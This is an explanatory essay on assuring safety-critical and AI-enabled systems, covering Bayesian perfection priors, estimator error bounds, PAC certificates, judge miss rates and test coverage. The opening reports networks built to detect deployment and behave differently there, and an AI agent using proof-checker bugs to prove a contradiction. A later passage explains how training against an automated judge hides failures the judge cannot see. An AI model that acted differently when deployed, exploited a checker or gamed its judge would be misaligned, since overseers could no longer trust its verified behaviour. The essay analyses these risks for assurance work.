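In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that detect the order and precision of the operations on the machine running them, and that behave differently once deployed. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable. Only an attacker would build such a network, so the result matters most when engineers verify a network from a supplier they don't trust. It also shows that the verifiers' guarantee applies to the output under exact arithmetic. Szász and colleagues argue that a guarantee about the deployed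 output is much harder to compute.

Tools that check a written proof step by step have a much smaller core, but that core can also contain errors. Kang and Kim report that version 4.32.1 of Lean, a widely used proof checker, fixed an error in the core that researchers had found with the help of an OpenAI model. Version 4.34.0 fixed three more, which AI-driven testing had exposed. An OpenAI agent used one of them to construct two separate proofs of a contradiction. Anyone who can prove a contradiction can prove anything, including that an unsafe cart is safe. Engineers can reduce this risk by checking the same proof with a second, independent tool, but a second tool won't detect a wrong specification.

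### Putting a number on the doubt

Reliability researchers combine a doubtful proof with tests by assigning a prior probability θ that the system contains no fault that could violate the safety property. Verification justifies a high θ, which the assessor then updates on the test results using Bayes' rule. Littlewood and Rushby call a system with no such fault "perfect". They distinguish perfection from having a valid proof, since a valid proof can rest on a wrong specification.

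Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, explain why θ, the probability that a system has no faults, is useful. A system without faults never fails, so a θ of 0.9 is enough for an assessor to be 90% sure that the system will survive 10,000 uses. Without θ, the assessor would have to show a failure probability of about 10⁻⁵ per use. But θ doesn't limit how often the system might fail if it does have faults. Few people would accept aircraft software that had a 90% chance of being fault-free but might otherwise fail on one flight in a hundred, so the assessor also needs tests.

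Suppose that the system is faulty with probability 1−θ, and that it then fails with probability q on each use. The chance that it passes n independent tests is

θ + (1−θ)(1−q)ⁿ.

The chance that it passes all n tests and then fails on the next use is (1−θ)q(1−q)ⁿ. Dividing the second expression by the first gives the expected failure probability after n clean tests:

(1−θ)q(1−q)ⁿ / (θ + (1−θ)(1−q)ⁿ).

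Nobody knows q, so the assessor uses the value that makes the result largest. A very small q does little harm, and the tests would almost certainly have exposed a large one, so the worst q is usually near 1/n. For large n, the maximum result is w/n, where w solves w·eʷ = (1−θ)/(eθ).

An assessor would normally spread belief over many values of q instead of picking one. Strigini and Povyakalo prove that this can't give a worse result than the worst single value. If any such spread is replaced with the single q that has the same chance of passing the n tests, the denominator stays the same, and the chance of also passing one more test falls or stays the same. Their formula gives the probability of surviving any number of further uses. For one further use, the expression above is 1 minus that probability.

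For 3,000 clean tests the results are as follows.

| θ | Worst q | Expected failure probability, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.00033 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 0.9 | 0.00035 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 0.5 | 0.00043 | 9.3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 0.1 | 0.00070 | 3.7 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 0.01 | 0.0012 | 8.8 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 0 | close to 1 | 1 |

The 3,000 clean tests don't help in the last row because, with θ = 0, the worst prior is complete certainty that the system fails almost every time. No evidence can change a belief like that. Even a θ of 0.01 removes this problem.

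This method is called conservative Bayesian inference because it assumes the worst case. With θ = 0.5 and a uniform prior for the faulty case, the expected failure probability after 3,000 clean tests would be 1.1 × 10⁻⁷, more than 800 times lower than the figure in the table. The uniform prior puts most of its weight on systems that would fail a test almost at once, so a few clean tests are enough to make the assessor very confident. Strigini and Povyakalo warn against treating such a prior as conservative because it looks pessimistic.

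They also warn that the worst prior depends on the question. If the assessor wants to know the probability that the system is perfect, the worst case is a fault so rare that no realistic test could reveal it. In that case, n clean tests do not change θ.

### What this means for the tests

Suppose P(V) = 0.9, and let θ = 0.9 be the probability that the real cart has no failing input in V. If the testers run no tests in V, a faulty cart could fail on every dry floor, so the worst-case contribution to p is P(V)(1 − θ) = 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. That is about 80 times the bound of 0.0011 that the three-region inequality gives if the proof is right. With 300 clean tests in V, the contribution falls to about 0.00012. The comparison with the bound is rough, because the contribution is an expected value that depends on a prior, while the bound is a limit at 95% confidence. It still suggests that engineers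 should keep a few hundred tests for the region they believe they have proved safe.

*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) applies the same reasoning to systems that must run for a very long time. With no other information, n hours without a failure support only about a 50% chance of another n hours without one. An assessor who is already 95% confident that the system has no faults can expect about 10n more. This is consistent with the worst-case formula, which gives at least a 96% chance of surviving those 10n hours. The chance never falls below 95% for any period, because the assessor started with 95% confidence that the system has no faults.

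They use this to approach a target of one failure in 10⁹ hours. Testing a single copy for that long would take about 115,000 years. If the first year of service amounts to 10⁵ hours, 10⁴ hours of testing are enough to begin, and each year without a failure then provides evidence to support operating for the next. Philip Koopman objects that the earliest users carry the most risk. Bloomfield and Rushby agree, but reply that the risk is tolerable from the first day if the prior confidence is justified. Koopman accepts the method on that condition, so the method depends heavily on how well anyone can justify θ.

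A single failure invalidates the argument, because the probability of perfection drops to zero and the worst case for q is again close to 1. Strigini and Povyakalo regard this as a strength, because engineers do withdraw a supposedly flawless product after a failure. A repaired version is a new product and needs a new θ.

### Adding a second channel

A small component is easier to prove correct than a large one, and some safety systems are designed around this fact. The Sizewell B nuclear plant in Britain has a primary protection system with about 100,000 lines of code and a much simpler, hard-wired secondary one. Either can shut down the reactor. Nobody thought the primary system could plausibly be free of faults, so it was required to have a failure probability of at most 0.001. The secondary system was simple enough to be what Littlewood and Rushby call "possibly perfect".

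Engineers can't normally multiply the failure probabilities of two channels to get the probability that both fail, because both tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. Littlewood and Rushby show that engineers can get an upper bound by multiplying the first channel's failure probability by the probability that the second is imperfect, meaning that it contains a fault. They assume that an imperfect second channel fails whenever the first does. The multiplication works because the second channel either has a fault or doesn't, whatever the input, so the first channel's failure on a particular input doesn't make a fault in the second more likely.

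An assessor's doubts about the two channels may still be connected, for example if the same people wrote both sets of requirements. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a term C for causes of failure that the channels share. With 0.001 for the first channel, 0.01 for the imperfection of the second and 10⁻⁵ for C, the total is about 2 × 10⁻⁵. If both channels improved to 10⁻⁴, their product would be only 10⁻⁸, but the total would still be about 10⁻⁵ because of C. They took the value of C from the limits that British nuclear assessors place on such claims, however good the evidence looks.

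### Can anyone justify θ?

Littlewood and Rushby consider probabilities of imperfection between 0.01 and 0.0001 credible, which means a θ between 0.99 and 0.9999. They also admit that nobody has experience assessing such numbers. All three verified systems described above had bugs, so an assessor who took them as a guide could hardly give a whole server a θ of 0.99. A hard-wired shutdown circuit is far simpler, and three research prototypes are a small sample, but there is still little evidence for a high θ.

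Strigini and Povyakalo suggest two sources of evidence. A company may have a record of similar products that turned out to be free of faults, or it may know what share of faults its verification usually catches. With either source, nobody can be certain that a past product had no faults. They therefore suggest that the assessor claim a probability θ that the failure probability is at most some tiny value, rather than exactly zero. If that value is 10⁻⁶, the figure for θ = 0.9 and 3,000 tests rises only from 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ to about 1.4 × 10⁻⁵. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, apply the same idea to a second channel that is "quasi-perfect". *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system* derives cautious values of θ from the operating record of earlier, similar systems.

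Rushby (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, proposed an experiment to test whether confidence that software has no faults predicts operation without failures. He notes that counting failures won't work for the best software, because nobody expects to see any.

A modest θ is easier to defend but achieves less. At θ = 0.1, the worst-case figure is 0.00037, close to the 0.00033 that a uniform prior gives with no proof. The large gains require a θ above 0.9, which is the hardest to defend.

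The objection is stronger for learned components. Bensalem and colleagues argue that failures of machine-learning models are so easy to find that a perfect, or even possibly perfect, model seems unlikely in a real application. Once testers have seen an object detector miss an obstacle, its θ is zero, and they must go back to counting failures.

Bloomfield and Rushby accept this. They treat the learned component as the unreliable channel and apply the claim of perfection to a simple, conventionally built guard that can override it. For example, a neural network could steer the cart while a small proven circuit applies the brakes whenever a rangefinder reads 3 metres or less. The value of θ then describes the circuit and its sensor. This is harder to do for a self-driving car because its guard must recognise other vehicles, which usually requires machine learning.

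## Why must an estimator's error be bounded everywhere?

A guard that brakes when its rangefinder reads 3 metres or less depends on the reading as well as on the circuit. The reading is an estimate, and most safety arguments contain at least one. An estimator is anything that stands in for the true behaviour or risk of a system. Four kinds are common:

- A surrogate model is a simpler model, fitted to data, that a verifier analyses in place of the real system.
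- A simulator computes what would happen in a test that nobody carries out physically.
- A risk score is a number that a program gives to each situation to express how dangerous it is.
- An automated judge decides from the record of a test whether the system failed.

In *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems*, Samari, Abate and colleagues (2026) survey ways to verify a system from data when nobody has a good model of it. They note that when a method first fits a model and then analyses it, the mismatch between the model and the real system remains difficult to quantify.

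### The margin step

Let r(x) be the true risk at input x and r̂(x) the estimate. For the cart, r(x) can be the stopping distance, which must not exceed τ = 3 metres. Suppose the estimate is never off by more than e, at any input in the region. This e is a uniform error bound. If a verifier proves that r̂(x) ≤ τ − e throughout the region, then at every input

r(x) ≤ r̂(x) + e ≤ (τ − e) + e = τ.

With e = 0.2 metres, the verifier must show that the estimated stopping distance never exceeds 2.8 metres. The true worst case on dry floors is 2.55 metres, so the estimate is at most 2.75 metres and the proof succeeds. With e = 0.3 metres, the limit drops to 2.7 metres but the estimate could be as high as 2.85 metres, so the verifier might fail to prove a true property. A proof is certain to exist only if the true risk is at most τ − 2e.

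### Why a small average error is not enough

Engineers who fit a surrogate usually know its average error, which can hide large errors in a few places. Suppose the cart's surrogate is exact on 99.9% of approaches but predicts a stopping distance one metre too short on the other 0.1%, which are all the approaches where the cart needs more than 2.8 metres. Its average error is only one millimetre. At full speed on the wettest floor, the cart needs 3.3 metres and the surrogate predicts 2.3. A verifier can therefore correctly prove that the estimate stays below 2.8 metres everywhere, even though the cart hits the obstacle in that case.

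An average error limits how common large errors can be. If the average is ē, the share of inputs with an error above e is at most ē/e, because a larger share would push the average above ē. For an average of one millimetre and e = 0.2 metres, that share is at most 0.5%. But this limit applies to the distribution the engineers averaged over, and the system may meet inputs with large errors more often than that.

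An optimiser is likely to select cases where the estimator's error is large. If a team uses a surrogate to compare 1,000 equally good controllers, and its errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres, the winner will on average look about 0.32 metres better than it is, because only the errors distinguish the controllers. The same selection can happen while the system is operating. A route planner that prefers routes with short predicted stopping distances will keep sending the cart to floors where the prediction is too short.

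In *Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable*, Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2022) show that a network's largest error can be much greater than its average error. They trained a network on 1,000 points of a wavy function of one variable. Its largest error was 0.19, nearly 70 times its average error of 0.0028.

They also prove that more data doesn't solve the problem in general. Suppose the unknown function is itself a ReLU network with d inputs, L layers of width up to 3d, and coefficients of size at most c. Any method that recovers every such function to within 1/1024 at every input needs at least

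2^d · c^(dL) · (3d)^(d(L−2))

samples. For d = 15, L = 7 and c = 2, that is about 10¹⁶⁰, far more than the number of atoms in the universe. The limit holds even if the method chooses each sample in the light of the earlier ones. For a small average error, the number of samples grows only polynomially with d. The theorem assumes that nobody knows anything about the function beyond the size of the network and its coefficients. Engineers who know more, for instance that a low-degree polynomial describes the braking well, can escape it.

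Simulators have the same problem. Let s be the share of inputs on which the real system fails but the simulated one passes. Every real failure either also happens in the simulator or is counted in s, so p ≤ p_sim + s. Millions of simulated runs can put a very low limit on p_sim, but only real tests can limit s. To show with 95% confidence that s is at most 0.001, the testers need 2,995 real runs without such a mismatch. If the cart also passed all those runs, the runs would support p ≤ 0.001 without any simulator.

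### What it costs to cover many quantities

Hoeffding's inequality also limits errors in both directions. If n tests each give a result between 0 and 1, the chance that their average differs from the true mean by more than e is at most 2·exp(−2ne²). Keeping this below δ requires

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2e²).

For e = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the bound requires about 18,400 tests. If only an underestimate of the risk matters, the 2 inside the logarithm disappears and about 15,000 tests are enough.

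To cover K quantities at once, the testers can add up the chances of error, as they did when they estimated P(T) from logs. This step is called the union bound. With an error chance of δ/K for each estimate, it gives

n ≥ ln(2K/δ) / (2e²).

For a million quantities this is about 87,500 tests, less than five times the number for one.

So few tests are enough only if each one provides information about all million quantities, as when engineers use one sample of approaches to compare a million candidate surrogates. If the quantities are instead the risks at a million different inputs, each input needs 87,500 tests of its own, for a total of 87.5 billion. Statistical learning theory mostly deals with the first problem and bounds the average error of every candidate at once. The margin step involves the second problem, because it requires a bound on one estimator's error at every input.

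Continuity can help bound the error at inputs between the tested ones. A function is Lipschitz continuous with constant L if its value changes by at most L per unit of distance. If the estimation error has a known constant L, and every input lies within a distance ρ of some tested grid point, then the error at any input is at most the largest error on the grid plus Lρ.

For the cart, with speeds up to 3 and braking rates from 1.5 to 4, the true stopping distance changes by at most 2.1 metres per unit of speed and 2 metres per unit of braking. If the surrogate's output changes no faster than this, the error can change up to twice as fast. A grid with steps of 0.02 has about 19,000 points and adds about 0.08 metres to e. The method works well here because the cart has only two inputs. With ten inputs and 100 steps along each, the grid would have 10²⁰ points. Random sets of points called ε-nets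 can replace the regular grid.

The engineers must also know L. The steepest slope in their data is not a safe substitute, because a steeper one could lie between two samples.

### Choosing a certificate from data

A safety certificate is a function whose existence proves that a system stays safe. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) explains that certificates are appealing because they replace a question about whole runs with a condition on individual states. The function is at least zero on a set of safe states, and the condition ensures that the system can always remain in that set.

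When the system's equations are unknown, engineers can look for a certificate that meets the condition on sampled steps. Because they choose it from infinitely many candidates after seeing the data, a union bound over the candidates is useless. Two theories address this problem.

The first uses the VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension, which is the largest number of points that a family of yes-or-no rules can label in every possible way. For example, the rules "brake if the obstacle is nearer than c", with one rule for each distance c, can label a single obstacle either way. They can't label two obstacles in all four ways, because no such rule brakes for the farther one and not for the nearer one, so the VC dimension is 1. On n obstacles at different distances, these infinitely many rules produce only n + 1 different patterns of answers, so a union bound over patterns works. In general, the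 number of patterns grows like a power of n whose exponent is the VC dimension.

The scenario approach applies when the candidates depend convexly, for example linearly, on their coefficients. The engineers solve an optimisation problem with one constraint for each of the N samples. With k unknowns, at most k of the samples determine the solution, and removing any other sample leaves it unchanged. A new sample can violate the solution only if it would be one of the determining samples when the problem is solved with all N + 1. Each of the N + 1 samples is equally likely to be one of these, so the probability of a violation is at most k/(N + 1).

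*PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* (Wu, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) applies both theories to systems with random disturbances and no known Lipschitz constant. Each sample is a random state in the safe set together with the state one step later. The result is that, with confidence 1−δ, at least a fraction 1−α₁ of the states in the safe set have a probability of at least 1−α₂ of still being in the set after one step.

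They first bound the chance that a random state and a random disturbance together violate the certificate's condition, and make it at most α₁α₂. If more than a share α₁ of states had a violation chance above α₂, the overall chance would exceed α₁α₂. For a certificate with m coefficients, the two theories require

- scenario approach: N ≥ (2/α₁α₂) · (ln(1/δ) + m + 1)
- VC dimension: N ≥ (5/α₁α₂) · (ln(4/δ) + (m + 1) · ln(40/α₁α₂)).

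With α₁ = α₂ = 0.01, δ = 0.001 and m = 10, the scenario approach needs about 358,000 samples, while the VC formula, for a VC dimension of 11, needs about 7.5 million. But the VC theory allows certificates that are not linear in their coefficients, such as some neural networks.

Both sample sizes are larger than necessary for the one-step claim. The procedure may set every coefficient to zero, which makes the certificate zero throughout the safe set and negative outside it. This certificate passes if every sampled step ended in the safe set, and no certificate passes if any step ended outside. The procedure therefore accepts exactly when the testers saw no failure. Leaving the safe set is a single event that doesn't depend on the choice of certificate, so the zero-failure bound applies directly, and about 69,000 samples are enough for the same claim. The larger samples are useful only if someone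 needs the shape of a non-trivial certificate for another purpose.

Testing the chosen candidate on a separate, held-out sample also avoids having to account for the choice in the guarantee. *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (2026) compares this holdout method with scenario optimisation and with conformal prediction, which sets an error margin from the ranked errors on fresh data. Only scenario optimisation produces the learned model and its guarantee together. All three methods assume independent samples from one distribution.

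### Why these bounds are loose for deep networks

A network with a million weights typically has a VC dimension of a million or more. At that dimension, the VC formula requires about 4.1 billion examples to limit the error to 1% at 95% confidence. For the 60,000 training images of MNIST, the formula gives a vacuous bound, with no limit below 100%, although such networks can classify new digits with an error of a few per cent or less.

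In 2017, Dziugaite and Roy used PAC-Bayesian theory to obtain informative error bounds for networks of this kind. The theory bounds the average error of a network whose weights contain random noise, and the bound is tighter when the network stays accurate under more noise. On a two-class version of MNIST, their bounds ranged from about 16% to 22%, while the true error was about 3%. These bounds are a real improvement on vacuous ones, but they are still far too loose for a safety claim.

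In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (2019), Nagarajan and Kolter argued that the form of the bound is part of the problem. A uniform convergence bound limits the gap between training error and true error for every candidate and nearly every training set at once. They constructed cases where, for each training set, the trained classifier has a small true error but misclassifies every example in a counterpart set of equally typical examples. A bound that covers all these pairs of classifier and counterpart set must be close to 100%, even if it is restricted to classifiers that training produces. They proved this only for constructed cases, so good bounds may still exist for other networks.

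Later researchers made progress by compressing networks, because a network that fits into fewer bits belongs to a smaller set of candidates. In 2024, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues used this idea in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* to get error bounds better than random guessing.

Bounds from training data matter when fresh tests are scarce. A safety team that can collect fresh tests after training rarely needs them, because the zero-failure bound then applies to a network of any size. Neither kind of bound limits the error at every input.

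### Surrogates that are right almost everywhere

Since a bound at every input is often out of reach, several methods settle for one that holds except on a small share α of inputs. The effect on the final claim is easy to derive. Suppose a verifier proves that the surrogate, with its error margin, is safe on every input. The real system can then fail only where the margin doesn't hold, so

p ≤ α, with the confidence of the sample that established α.

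A proof about the surrogate can't lower the bound on p below α, however thorough the proof is. If the surrogate covers only the tested region T, the bound becomes p ≤ P(T)·α + η.

Chen and colleagues used this reasoning for ordinary programs in 2015. They describe each run as a list of zeros and ones that records which way the program went at every branch. An algorithm learns a finite automaton, a simple machine that accepts or rejects such lists, to approximate the set of lists that can occur. It uses a solver to check whether particular lists are possible, and it tests each candidate automaton on random samples. When a sample exposes a mistake, the algorithm corrects the automaton and tests it again.

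A second automaton accepts every list that leads to an error in the program's source code. If it and the learned model accept no list in common, the model contains no error. Any error that can occur in the program must then be among the lists that the model wrongly leaves out, and their probability is at most ε at the chosen confidence. That probability is under the distribution from which the method samples its lists, which may differ from the distribution in actual use. In preliminary experiments, the method's tool found all the errors that the testing tool CREST could find.

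*Synthesis and Verification of Register Automata over Data Sequences (Technical Report)* (2025) gives a similar guarantee for automata that can also store data values. If the automaton disagrees with the system it represents on at most 1% of 14,979 samples, then with 95% confidence the true disagreement rate is at most 2%. A second bound limits how often the system is unstable on inputs where the two agree, and the final claim must account for both bounds. Interval models built from data, as in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025), instead widen each estimated probability into a range.

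For neural networks, the surrogate can be very crude. Liu and colleagues describe DeepPAC, a 2022 method, as a set of linear equations that approximate a network around one input, with error margins that hold at high confidence. Their own method for YOLO uses only a range for each output number. It starts from one image and a distribution of tiny changes to its pixels, and checks that the detector doesn't lose an object.

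The method runs the network on 30,000 changed images and records the range over which each output moves. It then uses 5,000 new changed images to find a single factor for widening all the ranges. Because only this factor is unknown, the scenario approach needs few samples, however many outputs the network has. A solver then checks whether YOLO's final stage, which discards overlapping boxes, keeps a correct box for the object at every point within the ranges. If the solver finds a counterexample, the method estimates how close the network's real outputs come to it, then either accepts the counterexample or removes that part of the ranges and tries again.

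Each such cut can remove some outputs that really occur, so after T rounds the exempted share is (1+T)α. With α = 0.0099, that share is about 11% after ten rounds but just under 2% after one. The one-round guarantee holds with 98% confidence and requires 37,000 samples in total. Liu and colleagues calculate that DeepPAC would need over 100 million samples for the same guarantee.

As with BaB-prob, sampling alone supports the same claim with much less work. It is enough for the detector to still find the object in all of 194 randomly changed copies of the image. The ranges are more useful if engineers want to check many properties, including ones they think of later, because further proofs over the same ranges do not lower the confidence. The method also missed some robust detections, certifying between 85% and 97% of those that survived a million random changes, depending on the network and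 the size of the changes.

### From one step to a whole run

An exempted share becomes more dangerous when a system takes many steps, because each step determines where the next one starts. Wu and colleagues suggest applying their one-step certificate again at every step, arguing that the exempted 1% remains meaningful wherever the system goes because it measures the size of a part of the safe set. That size stays the same, but the system's chance of being in the exempted part can change completely. Suppose the exempted states are those in a doorway that the cart uses on every trip. Even if the doorway made up only a ten-thousandth of the safe set, the cart could leave the safe set there every time without contradicting the certificate.

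A guarantee for a whole run needs a one-step bound that holds at all states at once. Suppose that from every state in a set, the chance of a bad step is at most ε, and that a good step keeps the system in the set. If the disturbances are independent, the system stays in the set for k steps with probability at least (1−ε)^k. For ε = 0.001, this lower bound is about 90% after 100 steps but only 37% after 1,000.

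Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions*, prove such a result. They assume that the engineers know the system's equations and lack only the distribution of the disturbances, from which they can draw independent samples. For each sampled disturbance, a solver can then enforce the certificate's condition at every state. Only the disturbances are a matter of chance, and the scenario approach needs

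M ≥ (2/ε) · (ln(1/δ) + m)

of them. The certificate must be linear in its m coefficients.

The same paper also has a VC theorem, but its guarantee applies to each state separately. For any given state, with confidence 1−δ, the next step is probably safe. This is weaker than having confidence 1−δ that the next step is probably safe from every state. Almost every sample could mislead the engineers about some state, even if few samples mislead them about any particular one. Wu and colleagues therefore don't extend that theorem to k steps.

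Certifying long runs takes many samples. To keep a system safe for 1,000 steps with probability 0.99, ε must be about 10⁻⁵, which takes about 3.4 million disturbance samples when m = 10 and δ = 0.001. Testing complete runs instead would take 688 runs without a failure, or 688,000 steps. But those tests support a claim only about runs that start as the tested ones did, whereas the certificate covers every starting state in its set. That set may also be very small or empty, because the certificate must hold under every sampled disturbance, including the rarest.

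(1−ε)^k falls towards zero as k grows, so it doesn't help with unlimited operation. Wu, Ong and Xue (2026), in *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions*, solve this by adding a proof. They look for a robust invariant set, which is a set of safe states that no possible disturbance can make the system leave. For the cart, this could be a charging bay where it parks. Sampling then only has to cover the trip to the bay.

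On a good step, the certificate's value grows by at least a factor γ until the system reaches the invariant set. If the value starts at β or more and can't exceed H outside that set, a system that takes only good steps reaches it within K = ⌊log(H/β)/log γ⌋ + 1 steps. It then stays safe forever, so the probability of permanent safety is at least (1−ε)^K. With γ = 1.1, H/β = 100 and ε = 0.001, K is 49 and the probability is at least 95%.

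They also prove that a robust invariant set must exist if the system can stay safe forever with positive probability from even one state, so this approach is less restrictive than it looks. The proof assumes that the equations are known and continuous, that all disturbances lie in a known bounded set, and that disturbances do occur near every point of that set. The guarantee depends most on the known bound. If a forklift can push the cart out of its bay and the engineers left forklifts out of the disturbance set, the bay isn't invariant, and more samples of ordinary disturbances won't reveal the mistake.

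### When the judge misses failures

The three-region bound assumed that whoever judges the tests recognises every failure. Suppose that an automated judge misses a share m of them. A test then ends in a reported failure with probability at least p(1−m), since false alarms can only add to the reports. If the tests show that reported failures have a probability of at most u, then

p(1−m) ≤ u, and so p ≤ u/(1−m).

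For 3,000 tests without a reported failure, at 95% confidence, the limits are as follows.

| Share of failures missed | Upper limit on p |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0010 |
| 0.1 | 0.0011 |
| 0.5 | 0.0020 |
| 0.9 | 0.010 |
| 0.99 | 0.10 |
| 1 | none |

Running twice as many tests makes up for a judge that misses half of all failures. Without the extra tests, such a judge would raise the total in the three-region example only from 0.0011 to 0.0012, because most of it comes from the outside region.

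To use the formula, the testers need an upper limit on m. If the judge recognises all of 100 known failures, the zero-failure bound puts m at no more than about 0.03 with 95% confidence. This bound uses up part of the overall δ and assumes that the 100 failures are a random sample of those that occur in use. Testers often violate this assumption without noticing, because if they collected the known failures using the same judge, the sample leaves out the failures that the judge misses.

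The judge's errors can also weaken a system that learns from its verdicts. *VeriBound* (2026) studies models trained on labels from formal verification tools to score individual reasoning steps. Its bound on the scoring error loosens as the tools become less accurate.

An average value of m is not enough if failures come in different kinds. Let p_j be the probability of a failure of kind j, and m_j the share of that kind that the judge misses. Without false alarms, reported failures have the probability

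p₁(1−m₁) + p₂(1−m₂) + …

If the judge always misses one kind of failure, the term for that kind is zero whatever its true probability, so no number of tests could limit that probability. Suppose a judge monitors the cart through a ceiling camera and can't detect contact below knee height. In a collection of 1,000 known failures, it detects all 950 damaged boxes and misses all 50 bruised ankles. Its m on this collection is 5%, which would raise the bound by only about 5%. But in a warehouse where people work among the carts, most failures could be bruised ankles.

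Training against the judge moves a system towards this case. Suppose the cart damages a box with probability 0.01 and bruises an ankle with probability 0.001, so the judge misses about 9% of failures. The engineers then adjust the controller until the judge reports no more failures. The cart no longer damages boxes but still bruises ankles, so the judge now misses every failure. To get a valid bound, the testers have to measure m again on the adjusted system's failures, and they need another way to find those failures.

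## What does it take for tests to cover the inputs that matter?

Even a judge that recognises every failure can't report one that the tests never trigger. Coverage is the extent to which tests reach the inputs that matter. Engineers measure it by probability, by distance, or by kind of input or code path. Only coverage measured by probability directly supports a PAC safety claim.

### Probability, distance and kind

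Testers who want coverage by probability draw inputs from the deployment distribution, which Bensalem and colleagues call the operational profile, a term from software engineering. If the profile is accurate, 2,995 independent draws have at least a 95% chance of including an input from any given set whose probability is 0.001 or more. The testers don't need to know where that set is or what its inputs have in common.

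Testers can cover inputs by distance, spreading their tests so that every possible input is close to a tested one. Suppose they divide the cart's speeds, from 0 to 3 metres per second, and its braking rates, from 1.5 to 4, into ten steps each, and run one test in the middle of each of the 100 cells. All 100 tests pass. In the test closest to failing, the cart has a speed of 2.85 and a braking rate of 1.625, and it stops in 2.78 metres. But collisions occur in the corner of that cell, where the speed is near 3 and the braking rate is near 1.5.

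A finer grid would find them, but the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions. With ten steps per axis, a ten-dimensional grid has 10¹⁰ cells, and a simulator that runs 1,000 tests a second would need about 116 days to test each cell once. With ten steps for each of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image, the grid has 10⁷⁸⁴ cells.

Even a very fine grid doesn't measure the failure probability p. The cart collides at about 0.16% of its grid points, eight times its failure probability of 0.02%, because fast approaches to very wet floors are rarer in use than on the grid. Coverage by distance can support a proof only with a limit on how much the behaviour changes between tested points.

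To cover inputs by kind, testers list the kinds, such as loaded and empty carts or dry and wet floors, and run at least one test of each. For ordinary software, they can list the branches of the code instead. Such a list exposes omissions. If no test has executed the branch that handles a broken rangefinder, the testers know they have no evidence about that branch. But passing a single test of each kind leaves the probability of failure on that kind almost unknown.

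Testers can combine coverage by kind with coverage by probability. Let w₁, w₂ and so on be the shares of the kinds in use, and p₁, p₂ and so on their failure probabilities. If the testers run n·w₁ random tests of the first kind, n·w₂ of the second, and so on, the chance that every test passes is

(1−p₁)^(n·w₁) · (1−p₂)^(n·w₂) · … ≤ (1−p)ⁿ,

because a weighted geometric mean never exceeds the arithmetic mean. The zero-failure bound therefore still holds, and no common kind is left out by bad luck.

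### Do structural measures track failures?

A neural network has few branches for tests to cover, so researchers have proposed measuring coverage of its neurons instead. Neuron coverage, introduced with the testing tool DeepXplore in 2017, is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold in at least one test. Later measures divide each neuron's output into ranges or are based on groups of neurons. Bensalem and colleagues doubt the analogy with code because a neuron doesn't have a clear meaning, as a program variable does.

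One problem is that full neuron coverage is easy to reach. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs activated close to 100% of the neurons, and reports that unusual behaviour still appeared after coverage reached that level.

Test sets with higher coverage also don't reliably produce more failures. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) built 200 test sets of 1,000 images each for a single network and compared one elaborate coverage measure with the share of adversarial inputs, which are inputs altered slightly to make the network fail. The correlation was −0.54, so sets with higher coverage tended to contain fewer adversarial inputs. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) compared seven coverage measures with faults in 210 configurations, covering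 six combinations of network and data at five test-set sizes, and concluded that coverage is not a good indicator of fault detection.

Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo*, extended the question to language models such as BERT, T5 and Llama-2. They added altered texts to a test set, some with changes that caused errors and others with harmless noise. The changes that caused errors raised coverage by only 0.32% more than the noise did. Coverage rose mainly because the texts were new, and the model's errors added little. Using coverage to guide the search for adversarial inputs produced only slightly more of them (4.56% more according to the paper's abstract, 3.35% according to its introduction).

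Coverage did better as a measure of variety. In 26 of 33 configurations, it was higher for a varied set of texts than for sets made of small variations on a few texts. This counts as a success only on the assumption that a more varied set should have higher coverage. Ren and colleagues took their test design from an earlier study, which Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) criticise for that assumption in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*.

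Kim and colleagues also found a basic flaw in NLC, the measure that study proposed. NLC uses the variance of neuron outputs, so extra tests can lower it. If two tests give a neuron the outputs +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Two more tests with outputs +5 and −5 reduce it to 62.5, although the testers now know more. NLC's designers suggested ignoring tests that lower the value, but then the value depends on the order of the tests, which reduced it by up to 10.42% in experiments. NLC also has no maximum, so testers can't use it to decide when to stop.

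Measuring coverage of inputs instead of neurons may be more useful. Kim and colleagues describe one such measure, input domain coverage, as strongly correlated with fault detection. But that correlation doesn't give an ε, because two test sets with the same coverage can come from different distributions.

### Extending local checks with an ε-net

The 2,995 draws will probably hit any one set of probability 0.001 chosen beforehand. An ε-net hits many such sets at once. It is a finite set of points, defined for a given family of sets called ranges, with at least one point in every range whose probability is ε or more. (Geometers also use the term for coverage by distance, where every input is within ε of some point in the set.) The family must be limited, because a family of every possible set would include the set of all untested inputs, which can have probability 1 but contains no test.

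*Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification* (Blohm, Indri and colleagues, 2025) uses ε-nets to extend checks on single images to a whole distribution. A classifier is robust around an image up to distance ρ if no image closer than ρ gets a different label. A classifier that met this condition for every possible image would have to give them all the same label, which would make it useless. Blohm and colleagues therefore require robustness only where the classifier's score for its chosen label is at least κ.

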